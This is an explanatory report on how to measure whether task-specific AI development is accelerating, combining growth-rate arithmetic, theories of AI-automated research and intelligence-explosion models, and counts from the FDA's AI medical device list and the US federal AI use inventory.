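# How Fast Task-Specific AI Systems Are Developed, and Whether the Pace Is Rising

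## What counts as a task-specific system and as speeding up

A task-specific AI system, also called narrow AI, is built or adapted to do one bounded kind of job, such as marking suspected abnormalities on medical scans, turning recorded speech into text, or forecasting the weather. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, is a single trained model that people can instruct to do many tasks without building a new system for each. When people say that the development of task-specific systems is speeding up, they may mean that more of them appear each year, that this number grows by a larger percentage each year, or that the systems get better at their jobs faster. These don't always happen together. The number appearing can rise every year while its percentage growth falls, and systems can multiply without improving any faster.

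In each example, someone could write down the limits of the job in advance, specifying the kind of input, the kind of output and the test of success. The researcher Eric Drexler's notion of an "AI service" is similar. The discussion forum LessWrong summarises it as a service that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. A bounded job can still be hard. Driving takes many skills at once, yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats self-driving cars as narrow systems.

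A model's size does not determine whether it is task-specific. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but does not specify how to check for these. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather falls outside the category, even if its training took ten times that many operations.

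Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed measuring breadth directly by testing a model in four areas of thinking, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combining the results into one score. Their worked examples show that the cut-off affects which models qualify as general-purpose, and they declined to set one. Where to draw the line between narrow and general is therefore partly a choice. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is a borderline case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, counts it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related problems, such as finding where a drug molecule would bind. Anyone counting task-specific systems has to decide whether to include AlphaFold 3, but measuring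 how fast protein prediction improves doesn't require that decision, because the task stays bounded whatever kind of model performs it.

### Hard cases

A derivative model is an existing base model that someone has trained further, compressed or otherwise altered. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, counts a model as a derivative if it inherits another model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but not if it only copies the design. This definition identifies derivatives well enough, but we can't use it to determine how many new systems they amount to.

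The total can depend heavily on the counting rule. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree consists of Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and its 146 derivatives. Of the eighteen models derived directly from Granite 3.1, five are fine-tunes, which were trained further on new data, and thirteen are quantizations, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. A fine-tune may do a new job, while a quantization normally does the same job on a cheaper machine. The Granite family could therefore count as one new model or 147, depending on the rule, and a sensible count of new task-specific systems would fall somewhere between.

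Counting by the Commission's rule gives a low number of systems. The rule treats later work by the original developer as part of the same model, and it makes an outside modifier responsible for a modified model only when the modification uses, as a rough guide, more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present. But the rule is meant to assign legal duties, and a fine-tune that teaches a language model to read radiology reports could fall far below the threshold and still be a new product to a hospital.

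*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) focuses on behaviour instead. Evaluators can test the original and modified models extensively and compare their abilities, or their answers to each question. An easier method is to predict the change from the amount of data or computation used in the modification. Both methods require a threshold for how much change is enough, and the paper argues that no threshold is objective. For counting task-specific systems, a workable rule is to include a derivative if its maker adapted it to a different bounded job, but not if it is only a smaller version of the original. Using the same rule for every year matters more than which rule is used, because a change of rule partway through a series can be mistaken for a change in the pace of development.

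General-purpose models with fixed instructions complicate the count in another way. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model and instructs it to discuss only orders and returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "system" to mean one or more models combined with other parts into a usable product. ChatGPT, for example, combines models with a chat window, web access and other components. The shop has therefore made a system, even though it has trained no model. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. By that test the chatbot's purpose is narrow, even though the model inside has no particular purpose. The chatbot therefore counts as a new task-specific system but not as a new model.

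A customer who types the same instruction into an ordinary chat window gets much the same service, but no register records it. If general-purpose models replace separate systems in this way, as some theories predict, the yearly count could fall even as AI takes on more tasks. A product's purpose can also be hard to determine. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds this a particular problem with general-purpose systems and with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor.

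A better version of an existing product counts as an improvement, and counting it as a new system as well would use one event as evidence for two different claims. For high-risk systems already in use, the AI Act's test is whether a change that the original assessment did not foresee affects compliance with the law or alters the intended purpose. A scan reader that misses fewer tumours after an update remains the same system if the update stays within the plan its maker submitted. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and one common route requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that later AI devices can use earlier ones as that reference point. A manufacturer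 with six authorisations may therefore have built six products or reworked one several times.

### Two questions about pace

The pace of development can be measured by how many new systems appear or by how fast systems for a given task improve, and the two measures can differ completely. Fifty companies might each release a scan reader this year, none of them better than last year's best. A single organisation's weather model might get markedly more accurate every year without adding to the count of new systems.

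For the first question the basic quantity is the yearly count, the number of new systems recorded in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which that count, or any other quantity, changes from one year to the next. Acceleration means a rise in the growth rate itself. A rising yearly count is not enough, as three invented series show:

| Yearly count | Growth rates | Doubling time, first growth rate to last | What is happening |
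|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 150, 200, 250 | 50%, 33%, 25% | 1.7 years to 3.1 years | More each year, but growth is slowing |
| 100, 150, 225, 338 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.7 years throughout | Steady growth |
| 100, 150, 240, 408 | 50%, 60%, 70% | 1.7 years to 1.3 years | Acceleration |

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If a count grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting size. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

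*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

If growth is 50% a year, *g* is 0.5 and the doubling time *T* is 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years. The doubling time shrinks when the growth rate rises.

Only the third series accelerates in the sense that its percentage growth rate rises. The second accelerates in the physicist's sense, because it adds 50 systems, then 75, then 113, but so does any quantity that grows by a constant percentage, such as savings at a fixed interest rate. The interesting claim about AI is usually that something has changed, and percentage growth is the better test for that. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, the first series bends down, the second is a straight line and the third bends up.

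Published work is not always so strict. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* describes 2025 as a year in which authorisation volume "continued to accelerate", which could mean either a larger count or faster percentage growth. Running totals can be even more misleading. A total of everything ever authorised can fall only if someone removes entries, so it rises even in a year when the yearly count collapses. A running total can also make acceleration look like a slowdown. The third series is the only one that accelerates, but its running totals, starting from zero, are 100, 250, 490 and 898, which grow by 150%, 96% and 83%.

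Chance variation can also change the apparent trend when counts are small. Suppose twelve extra systems had happened to appear in the second year of the third series, raising that year's count from 150 to 162 and leaving the other years unchanged. The first two growth rates would then be 62% and 48%, and the early acceleration would disappear. Real counts vary that much by chance, so three consecutive growth rates are weak evidence of acceleration. Record-keeping can distort the trend even more. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that same date. A chart of new models that didn't correct for this would show several years' models as created on a single day.

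To answer the second question, how fast systems improve at a task, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Acceleration here means a steeper slope in the scores, and the slope depends on the scale. If a system's accuracy goes from 80% to 90% to 96% over two years, progress slowed in percentage points, from a gain of ten to a gain of six. But the error rate fell from 20% to 10% to 4%, first by half and then by three fifths, so progress sped up by that measure. Both descriptions are correct, but percentage-point gains become useless for measuring acceleration near the top of a benchmark, because the best scores have too little room left to rise. Saturation is the point at which the best scores are so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell systems apart.

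Researchers can avoid saturation by combining results from many benchmarks, hard and easy, into a composite index, which measures capability on a single scale. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to test for acceleration on such a scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted past scores with a straight line, several curves that bend upward, and a line whose slope could change at a breakpoint date. The group then compared how well each predicted later results not used in the fit. For one measure, the length of task that AI models can complete, they took logarithms first so that steady percentage growth would appear as a straight line. They also guarded against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. That safeguard matters for narrow systems too, since a company that switches from yearly to monthly updates will set records more often without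 necessarily ending the year any further ahead.

### Signs of acceleration and their imitations

Several kinds of record could reveal acceleration. Each of them can also change for some other reason.

- The yearly count in a government register grows by a rising percentage. Wider coverage, meaning that the register records a larger share of the systems that exist, can imitate this; the FDA finds AI devices mainly through AI-related terms in their summaries, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, so a fashion for the word "AI" could lengthen its list.
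- Uploads to a model repository grow by a rising percentage. Looser definitions can imitate this if compressed copies start to count as new systems.
- Scores on a benchmark or composite index climb more steeply, on a scale that the analyst chose beforehand. More money can imitate better methods here, because developers can often buy a higher score with a larger training run.
- The cost of reaching a fixed result falls faster, perhaps because of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A supplier with more money can imitate this by selling below cost.
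- The time from the start of a project to a working system shrinks by a rising percentage. More developers on each project can imitate this, and so can a shift towards easier projects.
- AI agents save their users a growing share of the time it takes to build a system. A looser definition of a finished system can imitate this, if people later spend the saved hours on repairs.

Adding money and developers differs from the other imitations because it results in real extra systems. Suppose the number of people building task-specific systems grew by 50%, then 60%, then 70%, while each person's output stayed the same. The yearly count would accelerate, as in the third series, but no system would be quicker to make. This kind of growth lasts only while the number of developers keeps rising.

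## Theories of why development would speed up or slow down

A more lasting acceleration would require each developer to get more done as AI improves. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that this would happen because AI would automate the tasks of AI research. Drexler expected improvement to come from ordinary research and development, spread across many tools and people, rather than from a single AI agent rewriting its own code until it far exceeded human ability, as many earlier writers had imagined.

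### Services that build services

The argument starts from the services people want from AI, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, but people keep wanting new services, so someone has to keep producing new abilities. That work consists of several tasks: deciding what a system should do, designing, building and testing it, putting it into use, gathering feedback and upgrading it. AI can take over these tasks as it can others. Once it performs enough of them, developing new AI services becomes one of the services AI provides. The tools that do this come from AI research, so better research yields better tools, which speed up research again.

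None of the tools has to be general. In Drexler's account, a developer assembles trainable components, many of which were made earlier for other purposes. The developer then trains them on data for the task, measures the results and revises the design. Automation can begin with whichever step is easiest to automate. Over time, the developer's job shifts from writing code to describing the task and judging the product. A hospital that wanted a system to read scans for a rare disease might eventually supply only the scans and a definition of success.

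In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler gives an example that has already happened. A neural network learns using gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter its error. Researchers used to derive the gradients by hand for every new family of models. Software such as Theano automated the mathematics, so many more people could build neural networks. But Drexler concedes that easing one bottleneck brings only incremental change.

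The steps that better tools don't shorten limit how much those tools can speed up a project. Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans takes ten months to make, with eight months for building and training and two for hospital trials. Tools that cut the eight months to one would make the whole project more than three times as fast. Tools that cut them to zero would make it five times as fast, and further improvements in the tools would not help.

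This limit affects finished products more than basic research. Drexler thinks research on algorithms and training methods could run with little human involvement, because they don't act on the world directly. He expects many applications, which do, to need repeated rounds of work with people. AI could reduce the human effort this takes. A system that understands ordinary language can help clients say what they want, other systems can look for flaws in a design, and a widely used product can learn from all its users' corrections at once. Still, methods for building scan readers could improve much faster than the supply of finished scan readers grows.

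### One large model, adapted many times

Drexler's report appeared before large language models had shown how many tasks a single model can do. Readers could easily take it to mean that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate. The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that this would waste resources, and that it makes more sense to train one large model on broad data and then adapt it.

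Barnett illustrated the saving with invented figures. Suppose that training a model from scratch for any one task costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Automating one task costs the same either way, but automating ten costs $10 trillion with separate models and about $1 trillion with a shared one. Automation spreads task by task with separate models, whereas with a shared model very little happens until that model exists, and then systems for many tasks can follow in quick succession. Models become more general by degrees, so in practice the jump might stretch over several generations of models.

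General models can both raise and lower the yearly count of new task-specific systems. Adapting a general model is cheap, so it becomes worth automating jobs too small to justify a model of their own. But people can also use the general model directly instead of building a new system, which reduces the count.

A small specialised model is usually cheaper to run than a large general one, so running costs affect whether companies develop one. If adapting and compressing a model costs $10,000 and saves one cent per use, for example, the work pays for itself after a million uses. If general models become so cheap that the saving shrinks to a tenth of a cent, it takes ten million uses, and fewer companies will do it. If better tools instead cut the cost of adaptation to $1,000, a hundred thousand uses are enough. Cheaper general models therefore reduce the number of specialised models developed,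 while cheaper adaptation increases it, and either effect could be larger.

If Barnett's objection is right, the tools would look different, but Drexler's loop would still operate, because a general model that writes the code for adapting other models is providing a development service. Neither argument establishes how strong the loop is.

### When feedback becomes acceleration

Most technologies help to improve themselves to some extent. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for instance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask when feedback is strong enough for AI progress to accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They build on a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. In the form used by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D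 triggers an intelligence explosion?*, it amounts to

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

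Suppose first that effort grows at a steady rate. *A* can then grow steadily only if the rise in *E*^λ exactly offsets the fall in *A*^(−β). Taking logarithms, λ times the growth of *E* must equal β times the growth of *A*, so

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

The growth rate of *A* tends towards this rate by itself. If *A* grows faster than this, improvements get harder more quickly than the extra effort can make up for, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the extra effort more than makes up for the added difficulty, and growth speeds up.

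If λ = 1 and β = 2, then λ/β is one half, and *A* grows by 20% a year when effort grows by 44% a year, because 1.2² = 1.44. Researchers have to put in 44% more work every year to get the same percentage improvement as the year before. If effort then stops growing, progress slows because the problems keep getting harder. By the time *A* has risen another 20%, its growth rate has dropped to about 14%.

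Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* only if λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the feedback loop still exists, but each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four.

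Chan and colleagues work through a case in which λ/β is above 1. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three subfields of AI research, so λ/β is about 1.4. Each doubling of *A* then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. They call this kind of acceleration an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less.

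This second case doesn't apply directly to a single narrow task, because a weather model can't do research on weather models, however good it becomes. People and the general AI tools they use supply the research effort, so progress on forecasting follows the rule for outside effort. If new tools double everyone's productivity once and then stop improving, forecasting improves faster for a while and then returns to its old growth rate. With λ/β at one half, the software ends up about 1.4 times as good as it would otherwise have been. Progress on the narrow task keeps accelerating only if the growth rate of research effort keeps rising, which a strong feedback loop in general AI could cause.

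### Is the ratio above 1?

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to very capable AI, draws on Epoch AI's estimates of λ/β for several narrow tasks in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimates compare gains in software efficiency with growth in research effort. For image recognition, where effort is measured by the number of researchers, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need when learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

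These figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. Allowing for both, Forethought put the ratio for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a scenario with fixed computing hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of it. That range spans the threshold, but Forethought still considered a software-driven acceleration reasonably likely once AI could do all the research. It also expected the ratio to fall eventually, because there must be a limit to what software can achieve on given hardware.

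The estimates that Chan and colleagues use are also inconclusive. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1. Effort is hard to measure too, and here it is measured by the number of people who published papers in a field, which misses relevant work in neighbouring fields and may include people who contributed little.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the steady-growth rule to AI development as a whole. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, though their measure of effort includes computing power as well as people. For the loop to accelerate without outside help, they calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's composite index of capabilities must raise research effort by 15%. The actual increase, based on Anthropic engineers' own reports of how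 much AI helps them, was about 9%. Those reports probably overstate the help, so the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself during the period studied, early 2025 to mid-2026. But both papers predict that the effect of new models on research will keep growing, and an average over that period could hide a stronger effect at the end of it.

### The computing bottleneck

The simple loop includes only researchers as an input, but testing an idea in AI usually requires training a model, which takes chips. If researchers and computing power are substitutes, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by designing its experiments more carefully. If they are complements, like drivers and lorries, a million extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

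Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether compute and research labor are substitutes or complements. Their baseline model indicated that they are substitutes, but a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, indicated that they are complements. The answer therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, as Chan and colleagues explain, software alone probably can't drive an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms alone would not remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion.

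Forethought doubts that experiments have to grow so much. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also choose experiments better, stop them once the result is clear, and turn to methods that need little computation, such as better instructions for existing models. These replies are reasonable, but small experiments can miss benefits that appear at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when trained with a great deal of computation but fairly small gains otherwise, so a laboratory that tested it only on a small scale might have underrated it.

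In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list several reasons why an acceleration might not last. These include shortages of data and of computing power for training models, running AI systems as researchers and doing experiments. Gains might also be confined to particular algorithms, or to the skills that AI research requires. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

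If AI tools could improve only particular algorithms, progress would speed up and then slow down, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a system needs 50 units of computation for each of two steps, and AI tools can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. An observer who saw the first drop might mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration.

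Narrow tasks probably differ in which of these limits affect them most. Many small models need little computing power to train, so it should matter less for them than for the largest language models. Feedback may matter more. A program that plays a game or optimises code can be scored almost immediately after each attempt, and Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come sooner in such areas. In biology, progress may have to wait for laboratory results that are slow, noisy or expensive. Even a strong loop in AI research could therefore greatly speed up some task-specific systems while barely affecting others.

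### Predictions for counts, performance and costs

Few of these authors forecast the number of task-specific systems, but their mechanisms imply different patterns.

| Mechanism | Yearly count of new systems | Performance on a given task | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services develop new services (Drexler) | Growth rate rises as AI takes over more steps, until human guidance or testing limits it | Improves faster, unevenly across fields | Each new system costs less to develop |
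| Developers adapt a shared general model (Barnett) | Jumps after a capable general model arrives | Many tasks improve together when the shared model does | High for the general model, low for each adaptation |
| People use the general model directly (Barnett) | Stalls or falls, even as AI does more jobs | Can keep improving without new specialised systems | Almost no development cost, but often a higher cost per use |
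| Research effort grows steadily | Rises only if more effort goes into new products | Software improves by a steady percentage | Computation needed for a fixed result falls by a steady percentage |
| AI supplies the effort and λ/β exceeds 1 | Could accelerate where testing is quick | Accelerates where better software carries over to the task | Computation needed for a fixed result falls faster and faster |
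| AI supplies the effort and λ/β is below 1 | May surge when AI takes over, then slow | Speeds up at first, then slows | Falls quickly at first, then more slowly |
| Computing power limits research | Slows for systems that need large experiments | Depends increasingly on the supply of chips | Software savings slow unless computing power keeps growing |

Steady growth in *A* may not produce steady gains on a benchmark, because better software improves performance on some tasks more than others. The count is even harder to interpret, because it could fall either if developers ran out of useful ideas or if customers switched to general models.

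Evidence for a self-sustaining loop would have to show progress accelerating for more than a year or two, after accounting for growth in the number of researchers and the supply of chips. Yearly counts of finished products cannot show this on their own because they do not include either figure.

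## Counts from government registers

Counts of finished products can show whether more task-specific systems reach the market each year and whether that growth is speeding up, but they can't show whether there is a feedback loop. Two US registers have enough published totals to calculate more than one growth rate. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices covers three decades, and an inventory of AI uses in federal agencies has totals for 2023 to 2025.

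### How a device gets onto the FDA's list

A company that makes, say, software to flag possible strokes on brain scans usually asks the FDA for a 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 1,553 of the list's 1,614 entries, or 96%, came by this route. Another 40 used the De Novo route, which is for devices of low or moderate risk with no equivalent on the market. The remaining 21 had premarket approval, which is required for high-risk devices and involves submitting evidence of safety and effectiveness.

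After the FDA makes a De Novo grant for one device, later devices of the same type can use the easier 510(k) route. In 2018 it made such a grant for stroke-alert software, and by mid-2026 it had issued 85 more clearances for that type of product, to 27 groups of manufacturers. Across all product types, about 12% of 510(k) clearances followed a De Novo grant in this way.

The FDA's review takes a median of 142 days from submission to clearance, according to *2025 Year in Review* (2025) by Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through the process. Most devices cleared in the spring of 2025 had therefore been ready the previous winter. The FDA publishes a summary after its decision, and later adds the device to its list through a search for AI-related terms. The agency cautions on the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive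 and that a device whose summary appears too late for one update will be included in another.

These updates come irregularly. The list did not change from September 2024 until 10 July 2025, when the FDA added 211 devices at once, as Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* describes a later update, in early December, that covered decisions only through the end of September. Counting devices by the date they joined the list would show long gaps and sudden jumps, so analysts count by the date of the FDA's decision.

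Counting authorisations by decision date still undercounts the latest months. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a drug-industry consultancy, gives an example from the FDA's list. In October 2023 the list showed 108 authorisations for that year, but the September 2026 version shows 170 for the same months. An analyst working in late 2023 could easily have mistaken the missing 62 for a slowdown.

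### Authorisations since 2015

Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 6 authorisations in 2015, 80 in 2019 and 335 in 2025, all of which match the FDA's list. IntuitionLabs drew the counts below from the September 2026 version of that list. Mesko's counts differ from these by one in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023.

| Year | Authorisations | Change on the year before |
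|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | |
| 2016 | 18 | +200% |
| 2017 | 27 | +50% |
| 2018 | 65 | +141% |
| 2019 | 80 | +23% |
| 2020 | 114 | +43% |
| 2021 | 129 | +13% |
| 2022 | 162 | +26% |
| 2023 | 226 | +40% |
| 2024 | 235 | +4% |
| 2025 | 335 | +43% |
| 2026, January to June | 181 | +3% on January to June 2025 |

The number of devices the FDA authorised each year grew about 13.3-fold from 2015 to 2019, an average of 91% a year, which means it doubled about every 13 months. From 2019 to 2025 it grew about 4.2-fold, an average of 27% a year, with a doubling time of 2.9 years. The average growth rate was more than two thirds lower in the second period.

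The 2015 count of six devices is a small base for measuring growth, and it may be too low. The FDA began publishing the list in 2021, so it had to identify older devices afterwards, from documents whose writers had less reason to mention AI. It has since found more of them. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, which used the 2024 version of the list, counted 33 devices for 1995 to 2015, while the September 2026 version has 42. Missing early devices make early growth look too fast. But for growth to have been 27% a year throughout, the true 2015 count would have to be about 31, five times the listed one. An omission that large seems unlikely, so the slowdown after the first few years is probably real.

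The rapid growth seems to have ended around 2019. The count grew by an average of 64% a year from 2016 to 2019, then by about 27% a year from 2019 to 2022 and again from 2022 to 2025. If each year's count varies randomly around its trend, chance alone could shift the difference between the last two rates by more than ten percentage points either way, enough to hide a modest acceleration or slowdown.

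Growth rates for single years are much less reliable, because they can change a lot if a month's decisions fall on the other side of New Year. Growth rose from 4% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. If the FDA had made 25 of its 2025 decisions, about a month's work, at the end of 2024 instead, the two rates would have been 15% and 19%.

The study of the list's growth, specialties and pathways concludes that authorisation "continues to accelerate". Its main calculation can't support that, because it fits a single constant growth rate, 35% a year (95% confidence interval 27% to 44%), to the whole period from 2016 to 2025. If growth were accelerating, starting the fit later would give a higher rate, but the rate is 45% when the fit starts in 2010 and 25% when it starts in 2019.

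### Three totals for 2025

Published totals for 2025 include 295, 331 and 335. The lowest comes from Innolitics, which searched for AI devices with the help of AI instead of using the FDA's list, and warned that it might have missed some. It published its total on 20 December. Its monthly figures for January to November add up to 295, so the total leaves out December.

The figure of 331 comes from the FDA's list as of early March 2026. MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, and *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* both reported it. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* treated 331 as the full-year total because its authors downloaded the list two months after the year ended. By September the list had four more entries for that year, bringing the total to 335.

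These totals imply growth of 26%, 41% or 43% over the 235 authorisations of 2024. The 2024 figure is also uncertain. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, counted 253 for that year in the July 2025 version of the list. Late additions can't explain why a newer version would give a lower number. Lenz may have transposed two digits, but if 253 is the correct baseline, the 43% growth in 2025 falls to 32%.

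The 2026 list runs only to 29 June and includes 181 devices, 3% more than the 176 the FDA authorised in the same half of 2025. Doubling the half-year figure to 362 would suggest annual growth of 8%, but this assumes that the second half will match the first, and in 2025 only 159 authorisations came after June. Late summaries will probably add a few devices to the 2026 figure. If they add four, as they did to the 2025 total after March, first-half growth rises to 5%. That is still well below the average since 2019, though half a year is too short to establish a new trend.

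### New versions, scanners and new kinds of device

The study of growth and pathways merged entries that had the same manufacturer and essentially the same product name, so that reworked versions of a product would not be counted separately. This reduced 1,614 authorisations to 1,195 devices. The company Aidoc had 35 entries for six products, mostly because it extended its scan-triage software to one medical finding after another. Many of those entries could still count as separate systems, because detecting brain bleeds and detecting broken ribs are different bounded tasks, even if the tools share a name and much of their code.

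About a quarter of the entries are imaging machines, such as ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners, with built-in AI that reduces noise, positions the patient or takes measurements. They made up 27 of the 190 entries in 2016–2019, 120 of the 405 in 2020–2022, and 248 of the 977 between January 2023 and June 2026, so leaving them out changes the trend. A manufacturer that adds AI to its next scanner has made a task-specific component, but the entry also represents a scanner that it would have launched anyway.

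| Period | All entries per year | Growth per year since the previous period | Entries per year without imaging machines | Growth per year since the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 48 | | 41 | |
| 2020–2022 | 135 | 35% | 95 | 27% |
| January 2023–June 2026 | 279 | 25% | 208 | 27% |

Growth rates are measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the next. Growth in the full list slowed from 35% to 25%, but growth in everything except imaging machines stayed at 27%. Much of the apparent slowdown therefore comes from a burst of AI-equipped scanners around 2020. The split between imaging machines and everything else is approximate, because it relies on the FDA's product codes and a few pieces of software share a code with the machines.

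Signs of acceleration are clearer among new kinds of device. The FDA made 19 De Novo grants for AI devices before 2023 and 21 in the following three and a half years. The FDA also assigns product codes to types of device, and 23 codes appeared on the list for the first time in 2020–2022, compared with 80 between January 2023 and June 2026. Neurology authorisations rose from 6 to 53 over the same two periods, mostly for surgical guidance and for software that analyses brain recordings or sleep. AI therefore seems to have spread to new medical jobs faster than before, even though the total grew at a steady rate. However, the numbers are small, and a product code can be new to the list simply because an old type of device now includes AI. The FDA may also have changed how it identifies AI devices.

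### AI uses in federal agencies

The federal inventory counts uses of AI, regardless of who made the system. An executive order of December 2020 required agencies to list their uses, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies, collects the lists each year. The published total excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies leave out classified and sensitive uses.

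*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, gives the official definition of a use as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to do its work. Planned and retired uses count, but research counts only if it aims at an application for the agency itself. For 2025, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) separated individual entries from consolidated reports on certain widely used commercial AI, so an agency can give a chatbot to thousands of employees without adding an individual entry.

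One system can also produce many entries. If five agencies buy the same fraud detector, the inventory gains five entries, but developers have built at most one new system. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop about 63% of the uses for which agencies gave developer information. The inventory is better evidence of adoption than of how fast developers build systems.

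OMB's total for 2025 was 3,611 AI uses, up 69% from the revised 2024 total of 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported growth of 105% because they compared the 2025 total with an early 2024 total of 1,757. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the revised figure but still describes the increase as more than a doubling.

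NASA accounts for a large part of what remains. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much, and that the new list included research projects it had not reported before. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, says the overall rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

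| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Revised 2024 total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
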